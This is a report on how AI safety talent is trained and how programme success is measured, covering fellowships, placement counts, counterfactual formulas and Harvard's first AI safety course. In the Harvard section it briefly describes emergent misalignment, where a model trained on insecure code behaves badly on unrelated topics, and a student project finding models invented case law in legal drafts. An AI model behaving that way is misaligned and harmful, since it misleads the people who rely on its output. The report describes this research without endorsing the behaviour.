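# AI Safety Talent Pipelines: University Courses, Textbooks, Online Programmes and Mentoring, and How Their Success Is Measured

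## The routes into AI safety work

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Technical researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, examine their inner workings and design ways to keep them under human control. Policy specialists draft rules and standards and advise governments. Both groups work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

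Older fields get most of their recruits from university departments, but AI safety had few such departments. A handful of people at Cambridge who wanted to enter the field in 2021 found "no courses, no career paths, and few people to talk to", according to BlueDot Impact, the training organisation that grew out of their efforts. Recruitment and training therefore became a separate line of work, called field-building. Field-building means increasing the number, skill or coordination of people in a field, as opposed to doing the field's research. Field-builders often speak of a talent pipeline, the sequence of steps from first hearing of AI safety to holding a job in it.

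The usual argument for field-building is that an hour spent training other people may lead to many hours of research, as 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts it. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that does field-building itself, adds that the AI industry is outgrowing the safety field in money and staff. It estimates that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. It attributes some of that growth to the surge of public interest in language models. As evidence that field-building also contributed, it cites a survey by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, in which over 60% of several hundred respondents named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path.

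That survey reached people who had already entered the field. It cannot show whether a respondent who credits a course would otherwise have found another way in six months later. Funders need to know a programme's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is much harder to measure than the influence people remember.

### Six methods

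A university course teaches AI safety for credit towards a degree, with assignments and grades. An open textbook offers similar material free to anyone, including lecturers who want to build a course on it. Newcomers outside universities need such material most, and the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* include educational resources for them.

In an online cohort course, a small group reads set material and discusses it with a facilitator. A bootcamp replaces most of the discussion with programming. ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers, covers deep learning, the transformer architecture behind current language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes ARENA more as preparation for research programmes than as a research programme itself.

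A mentored research fellowship pairs a newcomer with an experienced researcher until the two have something to publish. The best known, MATS, is full-time and pays a stipend, while SPAR is part-time, remote and unpaid. Policy placements are the equivalent for government work, and fellows spend some months or longer at a think tank or in a public office. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of writing on hiring in the field, identifies roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles.

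| Method | Typical length | Who pays | How selective | How many people | Intended product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course for credit | One term | The university and its students | University admission, plus any prerequisites | One class at a time | Students with a tested grounding in the subject |
| Open textbook | Reader's own pace | Authors' employer or donors | Open to all | No fixed limit | Shared basic knowledge; teaching material |
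| Online cohort course | 25–40 hours, in one week or spread over several, at BlueDot Impact | Donors | Low | Over 10,000 BlueDot alumni, biosecurity students included | People who know the main arguments and can choose a direction |
| Short bootcamp | One week (ML4Good) to five weeks (ARENA) | Donors, with travel and housing at ARENA | Python and mathematics required at ARENA | A small class per round; ARENA's curriculum is public | Engineers able to run experiments on language models |
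| Mentored research fellowship | Ten weeks to five months full-time; about three months part-time | Donors or AI companies | Roughly 1–10% full-time; 13–20% for most SPAR applicants | 2,000–2,500 expected to finish in 2026 | A paper, benchmark or dataset, and a track record |
| Policy placement | Three months at IAPS, a policy institute; longer elsewhere | Mostly donors | High; one IAPS round drew thousands of applications | Mid-hundreds a year, a guess in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* | People who can advise governments or work inside them |

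A persistent applicant has better odds than the acceptance rates suggest. SPAR judges each project application separately, and in autumn 2025 it admitted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five. One project drew 249 applications and another drew five. Among full-time fellowships, Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, gives a rate of about 5% for the summer 2026 round of MATS. It also gives a maximum of 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship in autumn 2025, based on 32 participants and more than 2,000 applications. Many people presumably apply to several of these programmes, so the share who get into at least one must be higher than any one programme's figure.

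Outside universities, newcomers seldom pay for their training. The closest to an exception in the *Roadmap* is Algoverse, which charges tuition for its research programme but also runs a free safety fellowship funded by philanthropy. A reader objected to the tuition-funded programme in the comments, and the founder defended it as a route for students without access to a university laboratory. MATS, by contrast, gives each fellow $19,200, a further $24,000 of computing, and housing, food and travel. Because each place costs so much, it matters a good deal to donors whether the fellow would have found work in the field anyway.

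### One person's route

Student groups at many universities run AI safety reading groups, which require the least commitment of any step in the pipeline. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week version that meets weekly in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants, with no work between meetings. Students start with how neural networks learn and how fast AI is improving. They then cover how a model's goals can differ from those its developers intended, how to monitor such a model, and some law and policy, from liability to export controls. The final topic is research and careers in safety, which introduces students to the next step in the pipeline.

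She takes two BlueDot courses, one on strategy and one on technical safety. The *Roadmap* estimates that her certificate has some value to later programmes, although nearly all of them are harder to get into. She applies to ARENA, is not accepted, and works through its public exercises with an online study group.

Now she can run experiments but has no research to show. She applies to four SPAR projects and joins one, which she fits around her degree. Her team's first paper is accepted at a conference workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference, and she does a second part-time project to get a stronger result. The *Roadmap* expects most people to need several such rounds. It estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or something equivalent.

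A paper of that kind helps her get into MATS. For the winter 2027 round, MATS (2026) offers twelve weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $6,400 a month, and some fellows stay on for another six to twelve months. Her mentor works at an AI company. She meets other researchers in the shared office, and one of them encourages her to apply for the research post that becomes her first job. The *Roadmap* estimates that the whole transition takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case.

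Someone aiming at policy would take a different path after the reading group. 80,000 Hours suggests studying economics or political science, volunteering on a campaign to make contacts, and then doing a fellowship at IAPS or at Horizon, which places people in American policy institutions. The *Roadmap* advises experienced machine learning researchers to apply only to the top fellowships or directly for jobs.

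The student's reading group, BlueDot, SPAR and MATS can all truthfully list her among their alumni with jobs in AI safety, so adding up their successes would count her career four times. The later programmes also had much more evidence about her when they chose her. By the time she applied to MATS, she had spent more than a year showing that she was able and determined, so her later success is weak evidence of what MATS contributed. Researchers call it a selection effect when a good outcome reflects who was admitted rather than what the programme did for them.

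### From one camp to a year-round system

The first AI Safety Camp grew out of Linda Linsefors's search for people with whom she could do safety research. She went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 to look for them, and within a few months she and a group of volunteers had rented a hostel in Gran Canaria. AI Safety Camp's fact sheet *AISC 1* dates the camp to 12 to 22 April 2018 and records 31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 participants in five teams, though the organisers' own report gives slightly different numbers of applicants and acceptances. The teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days. The camp cost €11,572 in total, or €579 per participant.

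The organisers were unusually explicit that the camp was for people who already thought AI safety mattered and needed practice and collaborators. They did not try to persuade researchers from other fields. They hoped to accelerate people who would otherwise have entered the field later, and left it to others to redirect people who would not have entered at all. One of their two targets was for at least three participants to obtain funding or a research role within a year. Such a target measures progress, but people who were already entering the field could meet it without the camp's help.

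The next model came from Cambridge, where the reading groups of 2021 grew into BlueDot's courses and supplied the first recruits for MATS. Late that year the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) asked the discussion leaders of Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals groups to name promising participants, then interviewed them. SERI paid those it selected to spend six weeks, at ten hours a week, reading and rewriting existing research under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Based on the results, he decided who went on to two months of original work with a mentor. Selecting people by nomination, interview and trial work was sensible for a programme with a single mentor, but it means the early scholars can't be treated as typical members of a reading group.

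Open Philanthropy soon recommended $195,000 in grants for the initial programme, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists $1,008,127 for the second cohort. Four years later, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors, and in autumn 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year and added a track for founders and field-builders. The AI companies have also set up their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026). OpenAI's first runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

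### Fellows and jobs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish a research fellowship in 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos, which supports university safety groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, expect around 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 fellows in non-research programmes. These forecasts count places across many programmes, so anyone who completes two fellowships in the year is probably counted twice.

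The number of people employed in the field is even less certain. The newest overall figure, from 80,000 Hours, is over a thousand in 2025. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nobody has published a reasonably reliable headcount for 2026. Olson (2026) gave a partial count in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, for which the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The full text, in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies called the estimate too low but declined to supply a better one. Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts, so a few people may be counted as both fellows and staff in any comparison of the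 two groups.

On these figures, one year's research fellows outnumber the previous year's entire workforce by about two to one. The true ratio is probably lower, because the field has kept growing and such counts easily miss academics who do safety research under another name. BlueDot says "a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well, but doesn't explain how it reached that estimate. The totals depend heavily on who is counted as part of the field. For example, 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot alone with nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles, close to its figure for the whole field a year earlier.

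Even on the generous count, the field would have to grow very fast to give every fellow a new job. Some will return to a degree or a job they already hold, and others will start a second fellowship. Employers report that they are mainly short of experienced people, and most fellows are junior. When a fellow gets a junior research job, several others with similar training may have applied for it. If so, the programme has changed who does the work more than it has increased the amount of work done.

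## What success means and how programmes record it

Field-builders ultimately want to lower the chance that advanced AI does serious harm. Nobody can observe that chance, let alone measure how much a ten-week course has changed it. Programmes therefore count things they can see sooner.

Enrolment is the easiest measure to count, and mainly shows that people wanted to take the course. Completion shows that they kept coming, though some people finish a course after they have stopped learning from it, and others drop out because they have found a job. A test at the beginning and end would show how much they learned, but people who understand the case for AI safety may still return to careers in other fields, such as advertising software.

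Asking people what they plan to do next is a more direct way to measure careers, but plans often stall. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) counts 50 large changes of plan among readers the organisation had helped towards AI safety and several other fields. It estimated that 40% of these people were already having an impact. Another 30% had reached a milestone, such as starting graduate school, but were still building skills and credentials. The remaining 30% had reached no milestone, and most of them had applied to a graduate programme and were waiting for an offer. In its review of 2025, the careers organisation High Impact Professionals removed a few career transitions from its totals because they had never happened.

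The jobs participants get are stronger evidence of success than their career plans. Many programmes report a placement rate, the share of participants who later hold a job the programme counts as relevant. A safety researcher at a nonprofit clearly counts, but each programme decides whether to count an engineer who improves products at an AI company. Even when a job is clearly in safety, holding it is weak evidence that the person does good work.

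Outsiders can at least read a paper and judge it, but papers take time to appear, and they are a better measure of success for academic researchers than for people who run confidential tests for a company or brief a minister. A new organisation may matter more than any paper, since it can employ dozens of people. But so few participants start one that a single founder can make an ordinary cohort look outstanding.

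People disagree about whether AI safety work has reduced risk or increased it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. If they are right, a programme could place all its participants in AI safety jobs and still increase risk.

The more informative measures also take longer. 80,000 Hours coached 41 people in September 2017 and expected about four of them to make a large change of plan within six months, about eight within eighteen months, and more after that. An evaluation after six months would have missed at least half of the expected changes.

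### The counterfactual formula

Suppose that a programme settles on jobs as its measure. To get from a placement rate to the number of people it has added to the field, it has to subtract those who would have entered anyway. It also has to allow for replaceability, the extent to which someone equally good would otherwise have taken a participant's job. In words:

People added = participants × (share who enter − share who would have entered anyway) × share of jobs that nobody equally good would otherwise have taken

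In symbols:

A = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − r)

Here N is the number of participants, p₁ is the share who enter the field, p₀ is the share who would have entered without the programme, and r is the share of the resulting jobs that an equally good person would otherwise have filled.

An invented example shows how quickly the number shrinks. A fellowship admits 100 people and 60 of them enter the field, so its placement rate is 60%. If 45 would have entered anyway, the fellowship can take credit for 15. If equally good candidates would have filled four in five of those 15 jobs, the fellowship has added 3 people:

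100 × (0.60 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.80) = 3

The fellowship's staff can observe only the 60. The answer would be 1 if 55 of them had already been on their way and 9 if only 15 had been, but the placement rate would be the same in all three cases.

A programme can raise its placement rate while adding fewer people to the field. Suppose the fellowship becomes more selective and 80 of its next 100 fellows enter the field. If 70 of this stronger group would have entered anyway, the fellowship has added 10 people instead of 15.

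r depends on the kind of job. It is probably high for junior research posts, which attract many similarly trained applicants. 80,000 Hours argues that it can be much lower elsewhere. Some safety jobs draw hundreds of applications, but only a small fraction of applicants have what the employer wants, and those who do tend to receive several offers. So the gap between the best and second-best candidate is often large, and an employer filling a senior post may fail to hire anyone. A programme that produces one of these sought-after candidates may add more to the field than one that produces ten good junior researchers.

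80,000 Hours uses a simplified version of the calculation for BlueDot Impact, which has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption chosen to look modest, and the result depends on how it is interpreted. The result is about right if one in ten of those alumni would not be in the field without BlueDot. If the courses had raised the chance of entry by ten percentage points for all 7,000 participants, the answer would be 700. The calculation also omits replaceability. Applying the r of four in five from the invented example would reduce 100 careers to 20.

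### What the formula leaves out

The total excludes the 45 fellows who would have entered the field anyway, although the fellowship may have helped them too. If it brought each of them in six months early, together they would add 22.5 years of work, or 4.5 years after the same allowance for replaceability. The 3 added people would need eighteen months to do as much. Acceleration, which is the main aim of MATS, may therefore matter as much as recruitment for anyone who expects the most important decisions about AI within a few years.

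The benefit of speeding someone up is easy to overvalue, though. 80,000 Hours admits in *Our mistakes* that its estimates of this benefit failed to account properly for what the person would have gained in the meantime. Someone who spends six more months in a software job enters the field later but as a better engineer.

A simple count of people also misses the benefit of matching them to better roles. An experienced manager might retrain as a junior researcher because research is the route she has heard of, when she could do far more good running a research team, yet she would count as one person in the field in either role. Selective programmes also save employers work by testing people before they apply for jobs, even if every fellow would have found a job anyway. An evaluator could estimate this saving by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

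Founders fit the formula badly because they create jobs that had no other candidates. The people they hire may never have attended the programme, and N does not count those who didn't. Some of them will have left other safety organisations, so the size of the new organisation is not a fair measure of what the field has gained.

Other omissions make the formula's result too high. It treats replacement as all or nothing, so a job counts in full even if the runner-up would have done it 90% as well. It also ignores the resources the programme uses, including its mentors' working time. 80,000 Hours similarly admits that, in a survey asking employers how much their recent hires were worth, it gave too little thought to the senior staff time that hiring and managing new people can take.

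The hardest omission to correct is how much people differ in what they achieve. If one fellow does half of the cohort's valuable work, the fellowship's impact depends largely on whether she would have entered the field without it. The strongest applicants have the most ways into the field, which suggests she would have. But they also have the best offers from outside it, so the programme might have made the difference for her. We can't determine which is true from an average over 100 fellows.

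### Keeping track of participants

Most programmes learn about outcomes by surveying participants. An exit survey on the last day reaches nearly everyone but can record only opinions and plans. A follow-up survey some months later can cover jobs, but by then many people have stopped reading the programme's emails. Readers therefore need the response rate, the share of people sent the survey who answered it, to interpret the result. If 50 of 100 alumni reply and 40 of them have safety jobs, the placement rate is 80% among those who replied but could be anywhere from 40% to 90% among all 100.

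Who replies to an impact survey can depend on how a programme keeps in touch with people. 80,000 Hours found that people whose plans it had changed were much more likely to fill in its survey if they subscribed to its newsletter. In 2019 it removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage for about eight months. Sign-ups fell by about 40%, and it later thought that its impact evaluation might have suffered as well. The number of successes recorded also depends on how hard staff look for them. In two months of 2017, 80,000 Hours staff looked especially hard for large changes of plan and recorded 11 and 13, compared with about 7 in a normal month at that time. The organisation dated each change to the month in which it heard about it, so the extra searching made it look more successful in those months.

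Anyone can look up an alumnus's employer, job title and starting date on LinkedIn without needing a reply from them, and can do the same for applicants whom the programme rejected. Some people have no profile or an old one, and a title such as "research engineer" does not show whether the work concerns safety. Glass.ai's disputed count of safety staff at AI companies relied partly on such profiles. Searches of conference proceedings find published papers reliably, apart from occasional confusion between people with the same name, but miss nearly everything written for a government or inside a company.

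With any of these methods, four programmes can each count the same student as a success. A shared database would prevent this, and would also show what she had done before each programme admitted her. Kairos is building one, called Talent Commons, to share information about programme participants and job applicants with their consent.

Applicants supplied their details for an admissions decision, so using them to study later careers raises a problem of consent. Under British and European data-protection rules, a programme would need either fresh permission or a documented case that its interest in the research outweighs the applicants' interest in privacy. It would also be wise to remove names before the analysis. Asking for permission years later could introduce the same bias as a survey, because people who are doing well have more reason to agree than people whom the programme turned down.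 A consent box on the application form would reach everyone at the same stage, but applicants would need to believe that refusing will not count against them.

If employers also use a database for hiring, a good record in it from one programme may help someone get into the next programme and then into a job. A rejected applicant has no such record, so some of the later difference between the two would come from the database.

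### Quality-adjusted research years

Even with complete records, a funder still has to compare student researchers with professors, and work done now with work done in ten years. The Center for AI Safety commissioned models, published in 2023, that convert all of these into one unit, the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of full-time work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make machine learning models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

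*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula for one participant:

Q = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × v(t) × w(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

The term s weights the person's likely role, and a weights their ability. The integral adds up their research time, h, over 60 years, multiplied by the relevance of the topic, v, and their productivity compared with their peak, w. Later work counts for less because it is also multiplied by a time discount, d, and the probability that the person is still working in AI, k. The model calculates Q with and without the programme and divides the difference by the cost.

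In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would graduate in year 2 and work until year 60, a career of 58 years. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. The expected gain is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 for all ten, which is 58 research years per million dollars.

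The full model uses much stronger weights, counting a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist, so ARENA would need to produce ten engineers to equal one scientist. The model also discounts research by 20% for every year of delay, on the argument that early work in a fast-growing subfield shapes the work that follows. At that rate, a year of research eight years from now is worth about a sixth of a year today.

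| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million before adjusting for productivity, departures from AI and delay | After those adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, the Center's former summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Well-funded student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
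| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |

For comparison, in the model, paying a talented scientist to spend one year on a safety topic yields 170 research years per million dollars. The modellers assumed that the year would cost $500,000 and counted it as 84 research years, which puzzled readers of the post. They had assumed that the scientist had ten times average ability and that the topic was ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which multiply to 100 research years before discounts.

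Stipends thus appear twice as cost-effective as hiring the scientist directly. This difference means little, because switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant can change a programme's result a thousandfold. The ranking of the student programmes is somewhat more stable, though the student group comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. The post calls its inputs "first-pass guesses", and the organisers of Atlas had been too busy to check the inputs for their programme. Staff and practitioners also had to guess what students would have done without each programme, so the model provides no evidence about that counterfactual.

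The model counts only the participants' own careers and does not subtract what other people would have done in the same jobs. It also covers only technical research, so a student who goes on to draft AI legislation scores zero. This makes the unit unsuitable for programmes that try to combine technical and policy skills.

The Center does not appear to have kept using the unit regularly. A reader asked under the post whether the Center had changed its programmes because of the results or still relied on the method, and got no answer there. Others have since used the research year for their own rough estimates. Its most lasting use may be to make them write down their assumptions about delay and relevance, which they could skip if they reported only a placement rate.

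### Weighted changes of plan

80,000 Hours advised future donors and civil servants as well as researchers, so it needed a broader unit of success. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* requires that someone told 80,000 Hours it had caused them to change their intended career path, and that they thought the change increased their lifetime impact.

Staff then rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 for its size and expected value. A move to another graduate programme or a pledge to donate might get 0.1 or 1, and entering one of the organisation's priority careers usually got 10. The weighted sum was the number of "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". In 2017 staff recorded 728 changes at 0.1, 632 at 1 and 50 at 10:

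(728 × 0.1) + (632 × 1) + (50 × 10) ≈ 1,205

That was 31% more than in 2016. But during the year staff came to believe that some of the changes rated 10 were worth far more, so they added ratings of 100 and 1,000. On the new scale the total rose from about 1,200 to about 2,400, and one person rated 1,000 accounted for about two-fifths of the new total. The organisation's measured growth therefore depended heavily on how staff rated a few people.

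Impact Academy, a training organisation, modelled its own measure on this one. It was dissatisfied with classifying people as either highly engaged or not, because that gives an exceptional career the same weight as an ordinary one. Its measure scores each participant's observable outputs and expected career contribution, then adjusts for what would have happened without the programme. Graded scores capture large differences between people, but they make the total sensitive to a few individual ratings, as 80,000 Hours had found.

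Those ratings turned out to be too high. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the largest changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several described the organisation's role as much smaller than the review had reported. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two, and five of the changes rated 100 or more failed the stricter standard that 80,000 Hours then adopted. Staff had already investigated these cases individually, so a short survey that asks participants once whether a programme made the difference could easily be less accurate.

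80,000 Hours also reported that its standard for a rating of 10 had gradually risen, making its 2018 count about 20% too low. Many donors did not find the weighted total useful, and staff often did not find it useful for setting priorities. A target to triple the total in 2017 had favoured small changes, which were quicker to produce, and the organisation abandoned the target halfway through the year.

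In 2019, 80,000 Hours replaced the weighted total with two measures. The first counted changes that met fixed criteria, which was quicker and required less judgement. The second used detailed case studies of the "top" changes, those likely to account for most of the value. 80,000 Hours (2020) reported 188 changes of the first kind and a net 11 of the second, after removing an earlier case that no longer qualified.

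80,000 Hours also used the case studies to estimate discounted, impact-adjusted peak years. Each is roughly a year of work at the height of someone's career, weighted for its importance and discounted for delay. Compiling the figures took hundreds of hours, the results lagged events by years, and raters often disagreed about the same person. 80,000 Hours last did this analysis in 2020. By its 2022 review, it no longer relied on any single total and considered its case studies alongside user data and several surveys, including one run by its largest funder.

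## Class evaluations of university courses and textbooks

Students in most university courses fill in a form at the end about the teaching, reading and assignments. An AI safety course therefore produces some evidence about how it went without a separate survey. But departments use the forms mainly to improve teaching, and students complete them long before their careers are known.

Students spend more time on a course when it counts for academic credit. When Harvard (2025) surveyed the students in its first AI safety course, they reported spending an average of 5.5 hours a week on it outside class. The syllabus, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), lists thirteen weekly meetings of nearly three hours, so a typical student spent more than 100 hours on the course, compared with 25 to 40 hours for BlueDot Impact's online courses. Students have time for a credit course because it replaces another course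 in their degree, whereas they have to fit a reading group around their other evening activities.

Credit also attracts some students who would never join an AI safety group. Fourteen of the Harvard students gave a degree requirement as a reason for enrolling. One who was not especially worried about AI wrote that the course had been a very good introduction but had not entirely shifted their research interests. A professor can also help students in ways the organiser of a reading group usually can't, such as supervising a thesis, writing a reference or taking them into a research group.

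But field-builders give up speed and control when they rely on university courses. A department has to approve the course and pay teaching assistants, and the course lasts only as long as a professor wants to teach it. One Harvard student recommended the class to others but doubted it would ever run again.

### Harvard's CS 2881R

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI, where he works on alignment, taught the course in autumn 2025. Some months before the course, he asked other researchers for advice in *Call for suggestions*. He intended about 80% of the course to be technical, with research papers and hands-on projects, and also wanted to cover policy, forecasting and lessons from fields such as aviation safety. He did not plan to adopt anyone else's curriculum, saying he had never been able to teach from another person's material.

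*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, gives the fullest account of how the course worked. Rinberg reports that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course, roughly half of them experienced undergraduates and the rest graduate students.

In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak told applicants that he would limit numbers to allow proper discussion and because computing was scarce. To get a place, applicants had to complete a task during the summer that he called "homework zero", and he offered up to $40 towards its computing costs. They had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, the published finding that a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The staff then considered each applicant's score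 together with their background and interest in the course.

This was a good way to find people who could do the work, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Every student had already spent part of a summer on AI safety and shown that they could run an experiment. Some had done much more. In the first of the students' weekly blog posts, where Chooi, Siwek and Wang explain why they enrolled, Jay Chooi mentions that he already helped to run Harvard's AI safety student group. If he later becomes a safety researcher, the course will have played a small part at most.

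The class met on Thursdays. Barak gave some of the lectures, and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety nonprofits gave many of the others. Students read papers beforehand and discussed them on Perusall, a website for annotating texts together. In most weeks a group of about four also presented a small experiment related to the lecture. The presentations earned no credit, although Rinberg says they clearly took a lot of work. Barak's *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), written a few weeks into the term, lists them among what was going well. He particularly liked hearing about failed approaches, which researchers seldom present.

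Two assignments counted towards the grade. In the first, a mini-project, students recreated one of five papers with a small change, such as testing whether the result held on a different model. The second, a final project, could be a longer version of the mini-project or open-ended research. Each group had to meet a teaching assistant and write a one-page proposal, then submit a paper of five to ten pages and present a poster. Barak arranged to reimburse about $50 of expenses for each mini-project and $500 for each final project. Rinberg counted about 23 final projects, so they could have cost at most around $11,500, but most groups spent much less than their allowance.

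Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) presents 19 projects, many of which tested whether a published claim held up. Anthropic had reported that a model can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity. One group tried this on a much smaller open model, which named the concept 20% of the time, though the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Another group asked five language models to draft civil complaints for people without a lawyer, and found that between 5% and over 30% of the case law was invented. Rinberg came to think that universities are well placed to do this kind of checking, because many safety papers report that a method worked without exploring when it fails.

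Outsiders can read and judge these projects, which makes them better evidence of what students can do than any satisfaction score. They are weaker evidence of what students learned, because homework zero had already shown that the class could replicate a paper, and students were given no comparable task at the end to measure their improvement. The syllabus also encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could. Rinberg believed that the required twist still made them do more than run a coding assistant on somebody else's code, but he expected that better tools might eventually make the assignment too easy. If a course repeats the assignment every year, the projects may improve because of better tools.

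### What the students reported

Harvard sent its official evaluation to 65 students, and 44 (68%) responded. Few answered every question, and only 35 rated the course overall. They gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Twenty-three of them chose "excellent" and nobody chose "unsatisfactory".

| Question | Students who answered | Course mean | Department mean |
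|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Reading and other materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Instructor's enthusiasm | 28 | 4.75 | 4.51 |
| Instructor's accessibility outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |

The high overall score probably isn't explained by which students replied. The 30 students who gave no overall rating would have had to average about 3.5, halfway between "good" and "very good", to bring the class down to the department's mean. The comparison with that mean isn't entirely fair, though, because it presumably includes compulsory courses that many students took reluctantly, while Barak's students had competed for their places. They also had famous guests, free snacks and a workload that most of them found moderate or easy.

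The class scored below the department on only one of the general course questions, feedback on students' work. The gap of 0.09 could easily be chance with only 32 answers. The spread of ratings is more informative, as twelve students rated the feedback "excellent" and nine rated it "fair" or "unsatisfactory". In the comments, one student called it thorough and another said there had been barely any. Four assistants advised about 23 project groups, and most groups chose to meet Rinberg, the assistant most committed to AI safety, who had to keep the meetings strictly to half an hour. The quality of the feedback may have depended on which assistant a student got.

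Students complained more often about organisation. They learned about the projects late, sometimes got the reading less than a week before class, and had to follow the course across Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and Barak's own website. Several also wanted more technical material. The syllabus required proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, yet one student wrote that the course didn't use any real mathematics. Barak had the same worry in September, writing that the lectures were sometimes more philosophical than technical and that a course this broad could not go deeply into any topic.

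Class evaluations are good for finding problems like these, and staff can fix most of them. Rinberg recommends starting the final projects earlier, publishing the marking criteria with the assignments, and giving credit for the weekly presentations. The course ran again in autumn 2026, and Barak (2026) has posted student notes from the lectures, whose speakers include the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. If Harvard publishes the second evaluation too, readers can check whether the scores for feedback and assignments have risen.

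#### The complaint about industry

One student mainly criticised the course for taking "current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student considered much of that work speculative and flawed, and wanted the whole class to argue about it. But they wrote that there was little time to challenge the guests, that the room made it hard for students to see one another, and that the staff put nearly every session on YouTube, which discouraged controversial comments. They still recommended the course to anyone who wanted to know how the technology industry thinks about safety.

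Of the 29 students who answered the question, 27 agreed that they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But in a second, informal survey that he ran himself, Rinberg found a fairly strong desire for more time to question speakers.

Barak had seen the risk and disclosed in his syllabus that he worked for OpenAI. He invited students to raise any concerns with him, the other staff or the university, and wrote that he would consider the course a great success if its graduates worked on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. During the term he admitted that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, that he knew its methods best, and that he was not sure how well he was handling the conflict of interest. By then he had also booked speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, but nearly all the people on his list worked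 at AI companies or at nonprofits that study those companies' models.

Two readers of Rinberg's account disagreed about how much this matters. One was alarmed that OpenAI openly aims to build AI that can improve itself, and feared that courses with ties to the company would dismiss such dangers. Barak did devote a lecture to self-improving AI. The other reader thought an instructor could work for an AI company as long as students learned that many reasonable people object to what the companies do. This reader was more concerned that people with stronger worries about AI seldom get to teach such courses, because few hold computer science posts. If so, a field-builder who insists on an independent professor may end up with no course.

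#### Effects on students' plans

Harvard also asked whether the course had affected students' plans for future study or work. Of the 32 who answered, 18 (56%) chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", with nine choosing each. Eight chose "moderately", five "somewhat" and one "not at all".

Because the question did not cover what the effect was, a student who had decided to become a safety researcher and one who had decided against it could both tick "very much so". The written comments suggest that most effects were in the intended direction. One student now considered AI safety the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it more. Another had learned that research in the area was more achievable than they had thought. A third wrote that the course had strengthened an existing desire to do safety research, so it may have sped up this student's plans but did not change their direction.

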